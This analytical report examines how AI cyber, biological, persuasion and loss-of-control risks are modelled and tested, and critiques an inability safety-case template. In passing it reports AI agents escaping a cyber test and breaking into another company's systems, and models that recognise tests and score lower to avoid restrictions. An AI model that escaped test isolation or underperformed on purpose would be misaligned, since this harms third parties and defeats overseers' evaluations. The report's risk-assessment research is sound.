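Cyber risk models are relatively well developed. Security specialists had mapped the steps of an attack long before language models existed, and AI developers now use this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in its guide *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies often start from the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into stages, or from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' known tactics and techniques. They can also work backwards from past disasters such as the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017. A developer can then ask whether its model would remove a serious obstacle at each stage of an attack.

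These maps describe what human attackers have already done. Goemans and colleagues therefore divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, whose routes a developer can list and test, and novel attacks, which are unlike any known attack. For novel attacks they propose monitoring after release, since there may be no way to test for a route that nobody has foreseen. They had not seen earlier language models lead to a novel attack, and called the prospect speculative.

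Even the list of conventional attack routes has gaps, because governments keep some attack methods secret for national security. Goemans and colleagues count this among the defeaters of their own safety case template, meaning the reasons its argument could fail. Another gap, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that developers' frameworks focus on novices and generally include little about how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. The forum also leaves open how to weigh small gains for many novice attackers against one large gain for a single attacker.

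Experts know the stages of building a biological weapon too, and Bengio and colleagues reproduce a chart that marks where AI could assist. But experts disagree about whether the difficulty of acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures still stops most novices. If it does, better advice from a model adds less risk than it seems to. It is also unclear whether models mainly give novices an ability they lack or make people with expertise more efficient.

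There is less agreement about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say it requires an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree about which abilities would be enough, and at what level, and some think the worst outcomes are implausible. The AI Security Institute maps these risks with fault tree analysis, a method from nuclear and aviation safety that traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. This gives the analysis some structure, but analysts have to imagine the final failure, whereas cyber analysts can study real attacks.

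Much of the uncertainty about persuasion concerns what happens after a model has written something convincing. Distributing a message often costs more than producing it. Bengio and colleagues also report limited understanding of how AI manipulation works.

### Testing without doing harm

Cyber skills are unusually easy to test because testers can use real targets. They can put a real program with a real flaw on a practice machine, and a model that exploits the flaw has done the same technical work an attacker would do. The AI Security Institute had built more than 80 automated cyber tests by the time it published its research agenda, and the hardest required roughly the skill of a security expert.

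But the tests are only as safe as their isolation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test, so the test itself caused the kind of damage it was meant to warn about. Stronger isolation can reduce this danger, but it will become more expensive as models get better at escaping. Being safe to test is therefore a less permanent advantage than it looked in 2024.

Biologists face legal obstacles as well as physical ones. Bengio and colleagues explain that studying how AI could help with weapons, or even publishing the results, could accidentally break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless procedures that require similar skills, and hope that the results also apply to weapons work. Much of the relevant data is classified.

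Secrecy complicates comparisons between cyber and other AI risks. The AI Security Institute describes its cyber tests publicly but leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science, which covers models' scientific abilities and their misuse. Governments may understand biological risk considerably better than the literature suggests, and cyber risk may seem better understood partly because officials are willing to publish more about it.

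Tests for loss of control have a different weakness because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some score lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on them. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a check on whether it would sabotage its own answers. Cyber tests can have the same problem, but in tests for loss of control, concealment is part of the behaviour that testers are trying to detect.

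Persuasion is easy to measure in an experiment. Researchers ask people what they think, have them read a model's writing or talk to it, and ask again. One experiment covered by Bengio and colleagues had 76,977 participants, whose views on policy issues moved by about 12 percentage points after conversations with models. Realistic tests of harmful manipulation are harder to run because they would require researchers to manipulate people.

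### What a biology trial cost, and how it came out

Biology provides the clearest public example of what it takes to get from a model's test scores to evidence of what people can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

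The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had safety training but no instruction in the lab work, and had to figure out for themselves which methods and materials to use. Five tasks represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy.

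Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The groups differed more on growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with access also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which makes a modest benefit more plausible than none. But this finer analysis came after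 the main result, so it deserves less weight than a test fixed in advance.

The null result is weak evidence that models don't help novices. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or roughly 22,600 hours in total, but there were only nine completions. With so few, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of participants to succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. The designers and the survey respondents all overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much models would help them.

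The trial still helps in interpreting test scores. The models available to participants included o3, which, according to Bengio and colleagues, had outperformed 94 per cent of experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures. In the laboratory, the models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells.

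Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The models tested date from mid-2025, the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and people with more practice at using AI might have done better. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders named in the paper, and its members have an interest in a reassuring answer. But it had no authority over the study's design, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the participants began.

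### From scores to real harm

The biological result can't be assumed to hold for cyber, because a model can operate a computer itself, while in biology a novice has to turn its advice into skilled lab work. An agent can also act on its own answer, see that it failed and try again. This is a reason to expect cyber scores to predict real-world results better than biological scores do, and the July intrusion showed that hacking ability can carry over from tests to real systems.

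Any particular score on a cyber test may be misleading. In 2025 one AI system came in the top 3 per cent of picoCTF, a hacking contest at high-school level, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. Results from tests that let a model read a program's source code do not reliably transfer to targets whose code is hidden. Bengio and colleagues add that a benchmark can exaggerate ability if its answers were in the training data, and can understate the danger if a model fails at a step that a human partner could easily have helped it past. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a tester can't correct for them by simply lowering every score.

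Experiments on persuasion have a similar limitation. In a study of 25,982 people, model-written text moved opinions on policy by about 9 percentage points, and human-written text moved them by about 8. Such results show that models can write persuasively, but they provide little evidence of how models would affect an election, where people hear competing messages and have more reason to resist changing their minds.

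Estimates of expected damage are poor for all four harms. Companies and insurers can add up what ordinary cyberattacks cost, while the other three harms have no comparable record of losses. But Goemans and colleagues chose not to set a numerical risk limit in their cyber template, because they thought that nobody could yet evaluate one reliably and that a number would suggest more rigour than existed. More than a year later, the Frontier Model Forum still described such limits as difficult to implement and listed how to infer risk from test performance as an open question.

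### Whether cyber is only easier to measure

A sceptic could say that the comparison makes cyber risk look better understood than it is. Software can mark a hacking exercise in seconds, so researchers run a great many of them and collect a lot of scores. On this view, people understand the exercises and have mistaken that for understanding the risk.

Research on other harms suggests that measuring a model's capabilities does not show how much harm it causes in practice. Researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people and still do not know how much it matters outside experiments. In biology, high scores on written tests led informed people to expect a much larger effect than the trial found. There is no obvious reason why cyber should be different, and more capture-the-flag tests would not show what share of last year's intrusions would have failed without AI.

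Test scores are only part of the evidence on cyber risk. Investigators also have decades of attacks by people, a detailed account of the stages those attacks went through, and many reports of attackers using models. There is no comparable evidence for loss of control, and not much for biological weapons. Test scores are also more informative in cyber because testers can compare the tasks with what real attackers are known to do.

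The description in Goemans and colleagues is therefore fair for the routes that conventional attacks take and the individual skills they require. It overstates how well we understand the effect of models on real attacks, which Bengio and colleagues could not isolate, and the risk of rare, severe attacks, which are too few to support an estimate. We also don't know how much misuse goes unreported. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits, writing that a lack of reliable data on how much models help people makes an inability argument less credible, and that dealing with uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete may be the central difficulty for AI safety cases.

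How much these gaps matter depends on the model. If a model fails even at the easiest steps of the easiest known attacks, its developer can argue that it adds almost no risk without estimating how much damage AI does in general. If the model succeeds at those steps, the developer has to make that estimate, which depends on the parts of the subject that people understand least.

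## From attack scenario to expected damage

To estimate how much damage an AI model could add, an analyst first needs a risk model that specifies the attacker, the target and how the harm is done. Asking whether a model "helps with hacking" is too vague to answer with a number, because help that greatly improves an amateur's chances may be of no use to an intelligence agency, and a method that works on a small shop may fail against a bank.

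Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, wrote nine such scenarios in a project led by the research group SaferAI. They graded attackers on a five-step scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. Three of the scenarios show how much the cases differ:

- An amateur with a few days to spend and at most $1,000 deceives a small company or regional bank into paying a genuine invoice to the wrong account. In one real case, a man who posed as a construction company's employee diverted invoices worth $470,000.
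- A gang of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into a firm of 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, locks its files and demands a ransom of roughly $100,000.
- A leading state hacking unit gets malware into a defence or government network and copies secrets.

Spelling out the scenario makes it easier to see where a model might help an attacker. The amateur might benefit from a more convincing email. The gang is already competent, so it may gain more from extra labor than from advice. The state unit has skill and staff, so a model would probably need remarkable capabilities to add much. Any single measure of harm also fits some scenarios better than others. Murray and colleagues count all harm in dollars so that they can compare cases, but dollars capture the harm from a diverted invoice much better than the harm from stolen military secrets.

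### Where the attacker's effort goes

The Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares malware or an exploit, delivers it, uses it to break in, installs malware that keeps access open, controls that malware remotely, and finally carries out the theft or destruction that was the goal. If any stage fails, the attack usually ends.

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance at each of three stages and a 5 per cent chance at a fourth. The whole attack then succeeds about 3.6 per cent of the time. A model that makes one of the easy stages certain raises this to about 4 per cent, while a model that increases the chance at the hard stage to 50 per cent raises it to about 36 per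 cent.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly argues that the main danger is that AI could sharply cut the cost of attack stages that have so far been expensive. For example, finding a zero-day can take an expert months, which has limited such attacks to well-funded groups. The paper proposes tracking the change much as statisticians track inflation, by repeatedly pricing a basket of typical attacks and updating the basket as threats change.

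To fill the basket they studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's own files on past incidents. They settled on seven types of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a system until it stops working
- interception of other people's communications
- two common kinds of attack on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting
- attacks that use a zero-day

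The recorded attempts show what attackers wanted from AI, such as research on known flaws or better scam emails, but not how often AI's help made an attack succeed. Some of the evidence is about state-linked groups using Google's own Gemini models, so it is less informative about ordinary criminals or users of other models.

Rodriguez and colleagues then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen damaging attacks, the earliest from 2010. The experts estimated the working days and expenses for each stage, assuming that a specialist of median skill at Google did the work without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and counted any stage that took at least 10 per cent of the total as a bottleneck.

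Preparing the malware or exploit was the most expensive stage, at 36 per cent of the cost on average. Studying the target took 19 per cent, the final theft or destruction 18 per cent, and installation only 3 per cent. These figures are probably averages over all thirteen attacks, since the shares for the seven stages add up to about 100 per cent. The paper seems to describe them as averages over only the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck, but a stage that was a bottleneck could not average only 3 per cent of the cost. With so few cases, a single attack can distort an average. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds.

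On these figures, a model that did all the preparation for free would make a typical attack about a third cheaper. That is a large saving, but cutting most of the cost would require help at several stages. The effect could be much greater for a novice, because the experts priced the labour of a Google specialist, and someone who doesn't know how to write an exploit may never finish one, however many days they spend on it.

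The framework's last step is to test models on the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental 50 unpublished hacking tasks, and it solved 11: both trivial tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The model is now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest. The estimates of the resources each attack stage takes without AI don't depend on the model, so they are less out of date.

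The breakdown by skill shows why the working time a stage takes is an incomplete guide to how much AI help with it matters. The model did best on tasks about avoiding detection, succeeding at 40 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent for writing malware, 11 per cent for gathering information and 6 per cent for exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues link the ability to avoid detection mainly to installation and remote control, the two stages that take the fewest working days in their survey. Help with these stages would save an attacker little time, but it can still decide whether the attack succeeds, because an intruder whom the defenders notice may lose everything.

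### Skill, speed, volume and autonomy

A model can add to an attacker's powers in four ways, and each changes the expected damage differently.

Skill uplift means that attackers can do something they could not do before. It may raise their chance of success, bring a better-defended target within reach, or enable people who previously could not carry out any attack. Speed uplift means doing the same work in less time. It matters most when attackers are racing defenders, for instance to exploit a newly published flaw before victims install the fix.

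Volume uplift means more attacks. Murray and colleagues measure it by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, and comparing the result with and without AI. Autonomy uplift means the model works without a person choosing each step, so the group's working hours no longer limit what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fully autonomous system could work nonstop and attack many targets at once.

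The four often occur together, but one doesn't guarantee another. If a ransomware gang breaks in twice as fast but still has only one person to negotiate with victims, the saved time produces few extra attacks. An autonomous agent may be slow, or may fail so often that checking its work takes longer than doing the work by hand.

Skill, speed, volume and autonomy require different tests. A set of hacking problems can reveal skill. To measure speed, the tester has to time a person with and without the model. Volume depends on the price of an attempt and how much supervision it needs. Autonomy depends on how far the model gets before someone has to step in. Developers have tried to quantify uplift in several units. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Magic, an AI company, chose a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks, while an early OpenAI framework proposed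 a doubling of an operator's productivity.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The expected damage from one kind of attack in a year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss from each success. To take invented figures, suppose 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £50,000. That comes to 200 successful attacks and £10 million of damage a year.

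| Invented case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | £10 million |
| The model adds skill | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | £15 million |
| The model adds volume | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | £50 million |
| The model adds volume but is clumsy | 50,000 | 1% | 500 | £25 million |

A test of skill might detect the rise from 2 to 3 per cent, which adds £5 million. It would not detect the fivefold increase in attempts, which adds £40 million, because the model is no better at any single attack than the people using it. In the last row the model is worse than those people, and the damage still more than doubles. A developer therefore cannot show that a model adds no risk just by showing that it is less skilled than a typical criminal.

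If the model instead raised the success rate from 2 to 20 per cent, the gain in skill would matter more than a fivefold increase in attempts. The formula treats the inputs as independent, which they may not be. Fifty thousand attempts would attract more attention than ten thousand, defenders would learn to recognise them, and the easiest victims would run out.

An expected value also doesn't show how the damage is distributed. Two hundred thefts of £50,000 and one £10 million disaster give the same total, but a regulator might reasonably worry more about the disaster.

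### Estimates from experts and from a model

Murray and colleagues used the same four inputs and estimated each with and without AI. For the estimates without AI, they relied on past incidents, crime statistics and security companies' data, mostly from years when attackers made little use of models. Estimating a model's effect on crime from its test scores was harder. No objective data connect the two, so the researchers asked experts for their judgement. They had piloted this approach earlier that year in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

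The researchers used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag problems, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from schemes that pay people to report them. The researchers approached 43 security experts, nine of whom studied a scenario of a ransomware attack on a small firm. For each input, the experts imagined that attackers had a model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After discussing one another's reasoning, they answered again.

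Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for this one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security experts with different backgrounds. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges. This gave a spread of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and they rose further if a model was assumed to solve every benchmark task. At 2025 abilities, they rose most for the amateur's invoice fraud. Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools of that time would hinder a skilled group. But part of the fall was probably an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower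 ranges than the original data, which excluded the rare high values that raise an average.

Seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Murray and colleagues picked only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. The result for invoice fraud is also less reliable because that crime depends on deceiving people, and the paper acknowledges that neither benchmark tests deception.

In these estimates, none of the four inputs was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would increase the risk of arrest and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. This counts against the invented example's assumption that AI will multiply attempts by five.

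But volume is also what the simulated experts estimate least reliably. In the one scenario that human experts also judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

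The people also disagreed with each other. They differed most about quantities, and the disagreement grew as the imagined model became more capable. One person's estimate was a third of the value without AI, apparently because that person ignored this baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that other experts could see which input they disagree about, which seems the best use for them at present.

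### Starting from the world's losses

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts with the total damage that cybercrime does without AI. It uses a separate 2026 estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate includes what organisations spend on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a minimum, because many victims never report their losses.

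A model that raised the total by 1 per cent would add $5 billion of damage a year on the central estimate, or $1 billion to $10 billion across the range. Nobody could detect a 1 per cent rise in a total that may be wrong by a factor of five, so crime statistics could look normal while a model caused billions of dollars of harm.

Anterola and colleagues also account for how people access a model. They assign a value of 1 to a public online service, less than 1 to a service for approved users, and potentially more than 1 to downloadable weights, because users can copy the weights and remove the safeguards. Multiplying the expected damage by this value roughly compares forms of release. The values are illustrative assumptions, as are the paper's success rates and attack numbers.

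Better data would help, but much of it is not public. According to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), researchers have widely modelled the cost of cyber incidents, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count AI-enabled attacks on financial companies with at least 1,000 employees, and the breaches that followed, but found no public source with complete data for any year.

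The gap in data on failed attacks is even bigger. Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many attempts failed, but attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims may never notice them. The loss from a successful attack is the most researched input, and Anterola and colleagues assume in their main calculation that AI doesn't change it.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

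Murray and colleagues leave defenders' possible use of AI out of their estimates because they think attackers are likely to adopt it faster. If they are wrong, the estimates may be too high. This concerns the offence-defence balance, a term from military strategy for how much each side must invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines this balance for organisations that are slow to modernise.

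Even without AI, attackers have the advantage of needing to find only one serious flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes, however, that an attack usually takes several steps and that defenders may notice any of them. If a security team had a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) of noticing an intruder at each of seven stages, only about one intruder in five would get through unseen. AI could help the team watch more closely, but it could also help the intruder finish before anyone reacts.

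Defenders do well when they can look for flaws first. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61 per cent. Once a defender had made those fixes, an attacker with the same system would be left with the flaws that it could find but not fix. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, though.

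A company that finds a flaw in a program before release can fix it while there are no users to attack. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) therefore proposes that AI developers give early access to a small group of mature organisations on which many others depend.

Attackers already move so fast that defenders sometimes have only days to fix a newly disclosed flaw, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. An organisation that installs updates once a month can't keep up, however quickly AI writes the fix.

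Old equipment is harder to protect. The energy sector has systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet, and a security executive quoted by ITPro says older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern protections. Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker more there, because the defender can't fix the flaws they find. The owner can still disconnect the equipment from the internet or replace it, but both take money and planning.

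Critical services also have to be cautious about defensive AI tools, because a tool that wrongly shuts down part of a power station does damage of its own. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no standard way to assure the quality of these tools, which makes them hard to adopt where reliability is essential. Attackers can use AI tools without that assurance.

Over a longer period, AI will also change what there is to defend. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises a 2025 analysis by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to lead to more products and more complicated ones. He also thinks it may help people design products with fewer weaknesses, so the net effect could help or hurt defenders.

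The balance between attackers and defenders probably varies by organisation. A software company that tests its code before release and updates its customers' software automatically could well gain the advantage over attackers, while a water company with twenty-year-old control equipment probably won't for years. The NCSC similarly warned in May 2025 that a divide would grow between organisations that can keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that can't.

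That warning accompanied the agency's assessment to 2027. A newer assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the outlook to 2028.

*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, reports the agency's judgement for 2028 that attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. ITPro reports that the agency, in its annual report, expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states.

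The attacks in the 2028 forecast exploit flaws that people already know about, so the danger comes largely from speed and volume. A model could contribute to such attacks without discovering a new flaw, and a developer that tested only for the ability to find new flaws would miss this danger.

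## The inability argument, premise by premise

A developer does not have to estimate how much damage its model could add if it can show that the model is too weak to add any. Goemans and colleagues wrote their 2024 template for showing this. The template starts with a broad claim that nobody can test directly and replaces it with narrower and narrower claims, ending with one that a test score can settle.

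Their main example is the data analyst and the power grid. They call the analyst a *technical non-expert*, and the worry is that a model could make this person as effective as a *cybersecurity apprentice*, who has one to three years of professional experience. Slightly simplified, the claims run as follows:

1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even with its safeguards removed, and it poses no risk of novel attacks.
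3. The model cannot make the analyst as effective as an apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
4. The model stays within a score limit on two sets of practice tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
5. It stays within the limit in every test set-up that matters.
6. In the recorded test, it did not score higher than an apprentice.

Each narrower claim supports the one above it only if some further premise is true, for example that the practice tasks resemble the real work. Goemans and colleagues include many of these premises in the template and list eight defeaters. They assume three premises without giving evidence.

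### What counts as unacceptable

The top claim makes sense only if someone has decided how much cyber risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave that decision to others, because it depends on a model's benefits as well as its harms. Until someone sets a limit, no test result can show that the model exceeds it.

A real safety case has had this problem. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the argument never defined severe harm. The reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

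The cyber template is in a better position because its example sets a limit that testers can use. The model must not make the analyst as capable as an apprentice. However, the template doesn't connect that change to an amount of damage, so a developer would still have to defend the choice of limit.

### Novel attacks and the seven-day promise

Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, and say that the two categories must cover everything because they are opposites, but their own definitions leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel attack uses speculative AI abilities in ways that nobody yet knows. An attack that researchers have described but never seen in use fits neither definition. The developer can fix this by calling every attack novel unless it is conventional, but that makes more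 of the argument depend on its treatment of novel attacks, which is the weaker part.

Because nobody can test for novel attacks, the template relies on evidence that the developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues objected that no argument links this evidence to the claim of no risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had tried to supply one in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) by adding deadlines. In their version, monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the developer takes the model offline within one day after that. Attackers could then use the model for a new kind of attack for at most seven days.

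Seven days is a long time for an automated attack. At the pace reported for the Vapor Panda campaign, which was not novel in this sense, attackers could target about 130 organisations in that time. The first deadline also looks unrealistic. Barrett and colleagues point out that intruders try to stay hidden and sometimes exploit flaws for long periods before anyone notices. In July 2026, OpenAI took about eleven days to notice suspicious activity on its own network after its agents began to escape from a test it was running. Meeting the last deadline depends on executives being willing to withdraw a product that earns money, and Goemans and colleagues list the incentive to keep selling it as a defeater.

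If the developer has published the weights, it cannot take the model offline. All three deadlines have to be met, so good monitoring can't make up for this. The extra foresight that Goemans and colleagues ask for can't make up for it either, since they turned to monitoring because people may be unable to foresee novel attacks. The claim about novel attacks therefore has very little support for a model with published weights.

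Monitoring is a safeguard, and an inability argument has to work without safeguards. The template follows this rule for conventional attacks but relies on monitoring for novel ones. The fix is to replace the claim of no risk with the narrower claim that the developer would notice and stop novel misuse within a stated time. That claim belongs in a safeguards argument. Barrett and colleagues observe that weakening a claim in this way can raise confidence in it.

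The developer would still have to say how much harm could happen before it responded. Barrett and colleagues see a dilemma here, because judging that risk means judging attacks that nobody can yet describe. They suggest relying more on an argument that society is resilient enough to withstand what monitoring misses, but a model's developer has little control over that resilience.

### Whether failing the easiest scenario is enough

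A developer can't test every combination of attacker, method and target, so Goemans and colleagues ask it to test at least the "easiest" risk models. These are the scenarios that need the least sophisticated abilities among those that would cause unacceptable harm. If the model can't enable them, they think there is unlikely to be another area of high concern. The AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff helped write the template, calls such a model "very likely to be incapable of more difficult actions".

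This inference assumes that a model that fails easy tasks will also fail harder ones. That is roughly true of people, since someone who fails beginners' exercises will seldom solve professional ones, but models are less consistent. In the DeepMind test described earlier, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed half of the easy tasks but solved one of the twelve hard ones. Its success rate did fall as the tasks got harder, so the inference is a reasonable rule of thumb, but an exception could be the task an attacker needs.

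A bigger difficulty is that a strong attacker may need help with only one stage of an attack, even if the model is too weak to carry a novice through all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has four stages, and that a model working alone has a 5 per cent chance of completing each of the first three and a 60 per cent chance of completing the fourth. The analyst can contribute nothing and relies on the model throughout, so the attack succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts. An expert has a 90 per cent chance at each of the first three stages but only 10 per cent at the fourth. Using the model for the fourth stage raises the expert's overall chance of success from about 7 per cent to about 44 per cent. A developer that tested only the analyst's scenario would miss this increase and conclude that the model was harmless.

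It is not clear how often real models behave like this. The estimates by Murray and colleagues suggest the opposite pattern, with the largest rise in losses for fraud by an amateur and a fall for espionage by a state. But these estimates come from simulated experts, so they offer only weak reassurance.

A model may also be able to cause the harm by an easier route than the one the developer tests. DeepMind's safety case assumed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review* disputes this by citing two accidents. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. In both cases, privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause the damage without any stealth.

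The same kind of counterexample works against the cyber template. An attacker with a leaked or default password, as in some of the attacks of autumn 2026, may not need to find or exploit a software flaw. If the analyst can get into a power company that way, a model that fails both sets of practice tasks may still be useful for trying the passwords or for navigating the company's network once inside.

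The inference is safer when a developer draws a conclusion only if the model succeeds in the easiest scenario, which rules out an inability argument. If the model fails, it needs further tests in scenarios chosen to differ from the first, including one in which a skilled attacker lacks a single ability. This takes more work but does not change the template's structure, because developers can add as many scenarios as they want.

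### Attacker tiers as score limits

To decide what score is too high, Goemans and colleagues sort attackers into seven tiers. They define *uplift* as raising an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier.

| Tier | Skill | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical or security expertise | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical expertise, little or no security knowledge | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
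| Cybersecurity apprentice | 1 to 3 years of security experience | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | 3 to 10 years, with a specialism | Up to $1,000 |
| Cybersecurity expert | Named but not defined | Not stated |
| Moderately resourced state | Many specialists | Up to $1–10 million and several months |
| Well-resourced state | Deep expertise in every area | Up to $10 million–$1 billion and years |

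This definition ignores progress within a tier. If a model takes the analyst nine-tenths of the way to an apprentice's ability, that counts as zero uplift, even though a power company would have reason to worry about it.

The wording also allows a tie. The developer claims that the model cannot bring the analyst up to an apprentice's level, but the evidence is only that the model did not score *higher* than an apprentice. A model that matched the apprentice's score would pass the test and contradict the claim. A developer can avoid this by setting the limit well below the apprentice's score. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious limits anyway, because attackers may later get better performance from a model than the testers did.

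A limit of this kind also requires measuring how well people do without the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving the same tasks to non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search. They admit that volunteers in a study don't have the motives or constraints of real attackers. The choice of statistic also matters, because apprentices' scores vary. If the limit is the median apprentice's score, a model just below it does better than almost half of them.

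### Volume and autonomous action

The four lowest tiers have the same budget, so they differ only in skill. An apprentice who uses a model to attack fifty times as many companies stays in the same tier, so by this definition the model has provided no uplift. Yet a rise in the number of attacks can do more damage than a rise in skill. Goemans and colleagues were aware of this gap and left larger and more frequent attacks to later research.

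The omission is defensible for very weak models, because a model that fails at every attempt achieves no more in a thousand attempts than in one. This defence doesn't extend to work that an attacker can already do and the model can do cheaply, such as sorting through stolen data. For that work, the developer needs a separate claim about volume.

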